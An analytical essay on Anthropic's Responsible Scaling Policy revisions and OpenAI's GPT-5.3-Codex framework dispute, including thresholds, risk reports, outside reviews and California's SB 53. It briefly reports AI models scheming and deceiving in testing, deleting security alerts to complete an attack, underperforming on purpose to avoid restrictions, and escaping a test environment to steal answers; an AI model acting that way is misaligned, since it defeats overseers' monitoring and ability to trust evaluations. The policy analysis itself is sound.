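Judging Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 against AI R&D-4 posed a different problem. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it would assess the ability by "performance on representative tasks", but the May 2025 definition omits those words. A model that can't do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour programming tasks is clearly below the threshold. Once a model can do them, somebody has to decide whether it could also do a junior researcher's whole job. Anthropic's own researchers know that job best, so surveying them is sensible, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. The policy doesn't specify how many would have to agree, or what the company should do if they were divided.

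CBRN-4 is harder still, because few people know what a world-class bioweapons team can do. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 within two years. This implies that the leadership didn't think Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 had reached either level.

### Whether acting in doubt cost much

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards on, which avoided a pause that people could have called unnecessary. The company said the classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing power, and it expected them to block legitimate questions only in a narrow range of traffic. It gave no figure for either. Karnofsky's account suggests that the safeguards were a greater burden on staff time, including time spent handling complaints and deciding on exemptions. He was unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort.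 He also worried that the focus on protecting the weights had drawn attention away from duller security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

Clear evidence of high risk was still missing nine months later, so the safeguards may have been protecting people from a danger that Opus 4 didn't pose. If so, that was a fairly minor mistake, largely because Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before it needed them. It could start early because its policy described roughly what it would need. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic might have had to withdraw the model or stop training its successors because of the same doubt.

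### Whether a warning went unheeded

Anthropic determined that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 protections, and the evidence it published gives no strong reason to think otherwise. But outsiders had no agreed warning-sign tests for checking that conclusion. Anthropic did write a pilot report on sabotage, which METR reviewed, as a trial of the written case that AI R&D-4 would require. The report assessed the risk of Opus 4 causing catastrophic harm by acting on goals of its own. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require the report, since the company had found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

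Before the release, Apollo, an outside group that tested Opus 4 for sabotage, raised a different concern with Anthropic. A reader commenting on Lovely's article quoted Apollo as finding that an early version schemed and deceived so often that "we advise against deploying this model". The reader thought it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again to test the final version. Apollo's finding doesn't show that the released model behaved the same way. But scheming was not one of the policy's thresholds, and Anthropic required a written case about a model's goals only from AI R&D-4 upwards, so below that level the policy set no particular response to advice like Apollo's.

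The missing definition mattered more for later models. With Opus 4, Anthropic could respond to doubt by switching on safeguards that already existed. If it had been unable to rule out CBRN-4 for a later model, the same rule would have required safeguards it had not yet defined. The interim measures in Anthropic's policy wouldn't have helped, because they covered only ASL-3. Whoever judged the evidence would have known that admitting doubt could mean holding back the model until Anthropic had defined the standard and met it, which would have given them a strong incentive to find the model below the threshold.

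## Anthropic, 2026: the promise to pause is withdrawn

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the requirement that had created that incentive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite without that commitment. The company now promises to publish its reasoning about risk and to work towards a set of public safety goals. It promises to delay a model in only two situations, both narrow.

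### Separate plans for Anthropic and for everyone

Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Like METR before it, Anthropic worried that if a careful company stopped, the least careful one would set the pace. It added that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

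For each capability threshold, the policy now has one list of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and another of measures it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic says of the measures on the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
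|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Help a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument, but covering well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
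| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the risk and the monitoring in its reports | A strong argument that the model will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, stronger attacks on its own filters, and reports that an outsider reviews | A strong argument that no user, thief, employee or model will cause a catastrophe |

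For the first kind of model, Anthropic expects its own plan to meet the recommendation. The two lists differ most for models that automate research. For those, Anthropic recommends controls on everyone inside the company, "up to and including the company's CEO", and security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic plans projects to explore better security but does not promise to reach that level.

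Anthropic kept the ASL labels for protections it already has. It stopped writing lists of controls for future levels because it found them "overly rigid", so it no longer has to define ASL-4.

The public safety goals are in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. They are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic may change them, though it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report stating what its models can do, what safeguards they have, how much risk is left, and why the benefits justify that risk. In each report, it must also state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendation for the industry.

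The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable plays a "major role" in their case, the report must also be approved by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The new rule is stricter than the old policy, under which the two executives only had to inform the board. Anthropic has not specified who decides whether the argument has played a major role.

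### When Anthropic would still delay

Both remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models over the AI research threshold.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

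The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can. But if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

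Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each a few months from a model that would greatly speed up AI research, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies and Anthropic is free to go ahead.

A finding about biological weapons doesn't lead to a delay either. A model could cross both of the weapons thresholds without being "highly capable" in this sense. Anthropic would go against its stated plan if it released the model without ASL-3 safeguards, but it has not promised to wait for stronger ones.

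Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of the four revisions that followed between April and July.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on the promises to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold; adds that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances | No new duty |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |
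| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | None |
| 3.4, 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold; fewer employees see completely unredacted reports | May apply in fewer cases |

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even when neither promise applied. It presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Any company is free to pause its own work, so the sentence states an intention and gives outsiders little to hold Anthropic to.

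The May revision made the novel weapons threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. Under the February version, a model would reach it by "significantly" helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make something far worse than COVID-19. Under the May version, a model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as bad as COVID-19. The new wording is easier to picture but may not be easier to test, because so few people could judge whether a model had replaced such a specialist.

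Anthropic had more trouble with the AI research threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.0 kept the measure from AI R&D-5, which was two years of progress in one year. Some readers couldn't tell whether that meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling each researcher's output, and in April Anthropic chose the first meaning. In the July version's example, an improvement that would normally be ninefold in a year would have to be 81-fold to meet the threshold.

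Under the July wording, Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. The doubling is measured against both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. A model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost also counts. But the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, however much they contribute. Anthropic says this is because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace could continue without accelerating.

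### Karnofsky's argument for the change

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended the rewrite, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He starts from the "distortive pressures" on a company to find that a model is below a threshold when the company can't meet the requirements that apply above it. These pressures do harm before any model reaches the threshold, which is a reason to change the rule early.

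Anthropic had described a situation like this two weeks before the rewrite. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the old AI R&D-4 threshold, for automating a junior researcher's job, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a sabotage report anyway, because the required response was mostly a written argument about sabotage, which it knew how to produce. Anthropic could not meet the requirements as easily at the higher thresholds, because the ASL-4 safeguards were undefined. The conditions for slanting a finding existed, but none of this shows that anyone at Anthropic did so.

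There is a wide grey zone between failing to show that a model's risk is low and showing that it is high, and Opus 4 stayed in it for months. He also argues that a company that had promised to stop there would have no evidence that could persuade others to stop too.

Karnofsky also thinks goals change what a company does only when they are ambitious but achievable, and he gives the ASL-3 jailbreak defences as his example. If a goal is out of reach, people have more reason to argue about what it means than to start work. The Roadmap is based on this thinking, and Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

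Finally, he argues that policies that look vague can still have large effects. A regular public report makes someone write down the case for safety by a deadline, and colleagues who read it may object. A precise rule can also misdirect effort, as he suspects the focus on protecting model weights did.

The argument about distortion is a persuasive reason to drop a requirement that nobody can meet, but not to drop it without a replacement. Anthropic could have substituted an achievable requirement, such as a fixed wait of six weeks after any threshold finding while outsiders examine the evidence. The length of the delay would be known in advance, and staff would have much less reason to avoid the finding. The competition argument doesn't rule this out, because a six-week wait is unlikely to let the least careful developer dominate the industry.

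### What the critics say, and what he has answered

Some readers of Karnofsky's post were angrier about how Anthropic had described the old policy than about the new policy itself. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had, in almost every conversation, called the old policy an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had always included a warning that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't make similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. His reply addresses the charge that Anthropic violated the text of its policy, but not the complaint about what employees told people. Mowshowitz, who notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, also asks how much the company benefited from people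 who acted on them. Someone who took a job there in 2024 because of the promise to pause can't undo that decision now that the promise has been withdrawn.

One reader thought Karnofsky himself had been clear and consistent throughout. Another disagreed, because Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper that made the case for if-then commitments. Changing his mind after watching a policy operate for a year isn't a fault in itself, but it means one of the idea's main advocates no longer believes in its strictest form.

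Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he had never had the "tiniest credence" in the policy and so did not feel betrayed. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he asked others to notice that the cynics kept being right. A reader then asked where Yudkowsky had said beforehand that the policy was empty. Campos, at least, had written in 2023 that companies could change their standards later.

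Anthropic was the company best known for promising to pause, and withdrawing the promise before it had to keep it may make other companies' promises less credible too. Karnofsky addressed the worry that Anthropic was signalling that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does worse if neither trusts the other. The promise to match careful competitors partly answers this worry, since it offers cooperation to anyone who cooperates. But Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions are met, and it describes no way for competitors to convince each other that they are.

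He also considered what regulators would conclude. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would work best if third parties judged every leading developer's safety arguments, and a company that admits it can't stop alone strengthens the case for a law. Its critics doubt that it wants a strong law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, points to a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote for legal purposes. He calls it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says that it has no binding provisions on internal use. If the compliance framework is what counts under Californian law, outsiders will probably struggle to use that law when Anthropic breaks a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

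Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions that included strict biological filtering and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost the company a lot. They are decent evidence of how Anthropic uses its discretion, but they don't commit the company to deciding the same way next time.

The dropped promise came up again when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing the company of using its reputation for safety to win trust while stepping back from earlier commitments. Two Nobel laureates signed the statement, as did both people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to go faster.

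### Whether the new documents are any good

Anthropic may rewrite its Roadmap, so critics can fairly say it is not much of a promise. But the company has met some of the Roadmap's goals so far. By April it had launched its planned research projects on security and finished an internal report on data retention. Neither goal was very demanding, and launching a project doesn't make the model weights any safer.

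A third, harder goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting this goal by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and completed the goal on 6 October. This fits Karnofsky's idea of an ambitious but achievable goal. It was also one of the more precise goals, with a deadline and a comparison that Anthropic could have failed, although Anthropic graded the result itself.

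The policy doesn't guarantee that a Risk Report will be good. It lists the topics a report must cover, but a report with a weak argument on every topic would meet that requirement. Outside review is automatic only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Otherwise, the Trust can ask for a review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is substantive. The part on misaligned models alone runs to more than 60 pages and sets out a chain of separate claims, followed by ways they might be wrong. One is that models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

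METR then reviewed the part about automated research, with access to a private version and other company data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed" the AI research threshold by then.

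An informed outsider publicly questioned the company's most important threshold finding, and did so much better than an ordinary reader of the report could have. But this happened only on 5 November, more than three months after the date in question. Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, one week before that date. If the company had published its finding under both wordings, readers could have seen more easily whether the revision mattered.

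The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic's executives could go ahead with a model even if the company concluded that its risks were high. They could argue that the benefits were greater, and would need the approval of the board and the Trust if they also relied on what competitors were doing. Karnofsky's case for achievable goals explains why Anthropic works on safeguards, but doesn't give anyone a way to stop a release when the safeguards fall short.

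### The AI research threshold in November 2026

Soon after METR's review, Anthropic said that it had met its own AI research threshold. It had warned in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new text, in which Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

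Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going. The July wording allows for this, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubled pace.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, in a separate 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is just below the threshold of 2, which is well inside the interval. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If Anthropic had chosen the other reading of its threshold in April and taken such reports at face value, it would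 have easily passed the threshold.

Under the May 2025 policy, a model that doubled the pace of progress would have required at least ASL-4 security. The November 2026 finding requires much less. Anthropic's plan for this threshold is mostly work it had already begun, such as the security projects and the red-teaming system.

Even the automatic outside review may not apply yet. It applies only when a report covers a model that "crosses the threshold", and Anthropic has found that its research as a whole has met the threshold, but not that any particular model has. The threshold is a doubled pace of progress, which describes a company, so the wording doesn't settle which model, if any, counts as highly capable.

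The promises to delay are a little clearer, because the first also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Amodei has described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that all such competitors are safe. Unless Anthropic has unpublished evidence, neither promise seems to require a delay.

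This gives Karnofsky some support. Anthropic declared a serious threshold met before any model had clearly reached it, and it would have had strong reasons not to do so if the declaration had meant stopping. Legal risk may also explain the decision, since a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus. If the declaration was easier to make because little depended on it, the threshold now works mainly as a public warning.

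Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, which Amodei described as proactive. At the stock exchange, he went further than the policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) quotes him as promising to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe and will stay under human control. That promise has no exception for competitors, but Anthropic decides when it is confident. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* (2026), the company was also considering another policy update that month to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

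## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over what the framework required

On 5 February 2026, nineteen days before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In a safety report published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused the company of breaking that framework, and perhaps Californian law, in a dispute that is mostly about one row of a table.

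### How the Preparedness Framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, deals with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly worsens an existing danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. This rule first mattered with a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

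| Category | A model is at High if it can | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Strong security; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
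| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security |

Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. At High, only the cybersecurity row includes safeguards against it.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

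OpenAI specifies that its leadership decides, while many companies don't name a decision-maker. The advisers clearly have no veto. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decision afterwards.

The standard the group applies is much less clear. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much is sufficient. An appendix lists possible safeguards and ways of testing them, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat it as a checklist.

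The escape clause looks fairly strict. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admits publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the other developer. But elsewhere OpenAI tells the advisory group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies there, so a competitor's carelessness could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without announcing it.

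### A model that might have been at High

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each one required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It uses one test for each skill, and according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the new model was the first to pass all three tests.

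In professional "capture the flag" contests, where a model breaks into practice systems to retrieve a hidden text, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It found and exploited flaws in web applications 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for its predecessor. It improved more in simulated computer networks, where it completed 12 of 15 multi-step attacks and its predecessor completed 8. An attack counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

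These results don't establish that the model was at High. OpenAI calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient", partly because the simulated networks lack the defenders who might interrupt a real attack. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI treated it as High anyway because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. This was a cautious use of OpenAI's discretion, since the framework leaves the finding to "holistic judgment". Anthropic had taken the same position with Opus 4 because its policy required it.

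OpenAI then switched on its safeguards against misuse, including refusal training, a monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. Its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks for the monitor and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI promised to fix the jailbreaks its own testers had found, but decided that its other layers of protection allowed it to release the model anyway. The framework gives no figure for "sufficiently", so nobody can show that six jailbreaks were too many.

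The Midas Project's complaint was about a different danger, which comes from the model itself when a company's own staff use it.

### One row, two readings

OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" among those required at High in the cybersecurity row of its framework, with no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI explains that a model able to get round its sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) or monitoring could damage the company's ability to manage every other risk. But it attaches this danger to models that have the ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which means they can carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing them.

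The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as the rule and the risk column as the reason for it, so a model rated High in cybersecurity needs the safeguards as soon as OpenAI uses it widely. OpenAI reads the risk column as a limit on when the safeguards are required. On that reading, a model that can't act alone for long doesn't pose the risk described there, so it doesn't need the safeguards.

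A second table, on abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track, makes the requirement less clear. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is at High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this covers every model at High, autonomous or not. But because it appears in the autonomy row, it may apply only to models that have that ability. A similar row on undermining safeguards favours the narrower reading, since it starts with the same words and then refers to "the discovered capability", which implies that one has been found. The column is also headed "Potential response", which is weaker than a promise. And if the literal reading were right, OpenAI would have had to produce such a report when it first treated a model as High in biology, well before GPT-5.3-Codex.

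The appendix gives the Midas Project better support. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use, alone or together, to show that it has dealt with misalignment. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test showing that it lacks long-range autonomy. The framework therefore already treated OpenAI's argument as a way to meet the requirement. It is hard to see why OpenAI would list lack of autonomy there if a model without autonomy was exempt from the start.

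The dispute affects what OpenAI has to prove. If the requirement applies, OpenAI must show that the model lacks autonomy, but if the model is exempt until proven autonomous, OpenAI only has to say that it hasn't seen the ability. OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The same card treats the model as High in cybersecurity because OpenAI could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because OpenAI had no evidence of it.

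There was some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the results in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one network, the model set off too many alarms to finish the task, so it found a key in a log file, got into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes having it build a design tool, which it worked on for about 25 hours without interruption. None of this proves that the model had the ability OpenAI defined, since building a design tool is not a cyberattack and Irregular's result points the other way, but it would have made it hard to show that the model lacked that ability.

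The framework does not define "large-scale" either. OpenAI wrote that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training and deployment of later ones, and that it monitored all internal Codex use with standard tools. That sounds like large-scale use. OpenAI's public defence relied on autonomy and did not address scale.

### The complaint and OpenAI's answer

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that the High rating called for misalignment safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Even if the rules were unclear, it said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called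 the case "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had been through the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy, according to the stand-in tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework could give the wrong impression. The company said it had always meant that a model needs the safeguards only when it also has long-range autonomy, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

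Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account and reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. She also writes that OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

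OpenAI acknowledged less than that. It wrote that it checks its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that such checks don't prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal use would need. Monitoring is only one of the five claims it could have relied on, and it thought the monitoring showed that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But it doesn't say it finished such a report on other grounds. Outside tests by Apollo would also have complicated the argument from inability. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage skill, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and Apollo warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. Apollo found little covert deception, but sometimes saw the model underperform on purpose to avoid restrictions on its deployment.

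OpenAI may well be right about what its drafters meant, because the phrase "in conjunction with" must have some purpose, but the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Under either reading, the passage fails the British test of whether several observers with the same information would agree. The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, because it announced the reading that suited it in the same document as the model it needed that reading for, when it could have published a corrected framework first.

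The disputed requirement is about internal use. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI should have kept the model from most of its staff until the safeguards were ready. That pause might have been unnecessary, since neither side pointed to any harm from staff use, and it would have slowed OpenAI, which was using the model to build its successors. OpenAI might have avoided choosing between a pause and a disputed internal release by writing a limited safeguards report. It could have set out its evidence on autonomy, admitted the gaps in its tests, and let the advisory group say in writing whether that was enough.

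### What became of the complaint

A spokesperson for California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No fine or official finding was publicly known by December 2026. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

The dispute resumed in July, when two later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston as saying that a model which could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". A spokesperson promised a technical report once OpenAI finished a review with outside advisers.

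The break-in doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. It also happened during a test rather than in everyday use by staff, so a report on large-scale internal deployment might not have prevented it. But a model did get past one of the technical barriers named in the disputed row, about five months after OpenAI decided the row didn't yet apply.

### Why the wording has legal weight

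California's Senate Bill 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but leaves them free to decide much of what they promise. It aims to prevent catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law also prohibits these developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about whether they comply with their frameworks. The Attorney General enforces the law.

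If OpenAI had written that no more than 100 employees may use a model rated High in cybersecurity until the company has finished a misalignment safeguards report, the Attorney General would need only a count of users and the date of the report to show a violation. Under the actual text, the state would first have to persuade a court that the safeguards column means what the Midas Project thinks it means, and then argue about the meaning of "large-scale". A lawyer advising the company on its next framework would probably prefer the actual text because it is harder to enforce.

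An ambiguous framework could also help a company defend a false claim that it complied. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists among the late amendments an exemption for false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The more readings a framework allows, the easier it is to argue that "we complied" was reasonable. This is an inference from the text of the law, and no court is known to have ruled on it. Vague wording is also risky for the company, because a court could later adopt the stricter reading. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of the breach. Fear of such penalties might lead a company's lawyers to hold back a harmless model.

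The same amendments lowered the maximum penalty for each violation from $10 million to $1 million. Gallagher compares the new maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and concludes that the fine is a weak deterrent. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules might hurt the company more than the fine.

Outsiders would find a promise about internal use especially hard to check. Lawmakers dropped risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure rules, and developers now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The public therefore depends heavily on employees to report a breach like the one the Midas Project alleged.

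SB 53 protects those employees if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about a violation, but the company then investigates itself. In February 2026, an employee who thought GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards would have had to decide whether her reading of a table gave her "reasonable cause", knowing that OpenAI had just published the opposite reading.

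### What the other laws would have changed

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow frameworks, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody could have used it against OpenAI in 2026. Gallagher complains that the Californian and New York laws and the European Union's Code of Practice let companies decide what their frameworks contain and check for themselves whether they follow them.

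The measurable risk tiers in the EU's Code would help in a dispute over whether a model has reached a threshold. They would have helped less here, because both sides accepted that OpenAI was treating the model as High and disagreed about what the framework then required. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is meant to make good frameworks easier to write. It draws mainly on the Code, and any company may copy it, though parts of it are placeholders.

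A company can also leave its detailed promises out of the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then, just before the law took effect, published a separate compliance framework, which Calvin later criticised. Gallagher says this framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. OpenAI's critics, by contrast, could cite a specific requirement in its framework. If companies learn from the Codex dispute that specific requirements attract legal complaints, more of them may do what Anthropic did.

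Gallagher also reports an argument by Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but wants someone other than the companies to do it. Her model is American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Ball's point is a good reason not to fix a particular test or filter in law, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to leave unclear whether its own requirement applies. A law could require companies to make that clear without choosing any technical standard. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for frameworks.

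OpenAI asked California for a stricter law in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training, after the Hugging Face break-in triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. An expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's motive. The change would extend the law to unreleased models, where the Codex dispute began, but OpenAI would still write its own requirements for them.

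## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: a rule to halt development meets its first case

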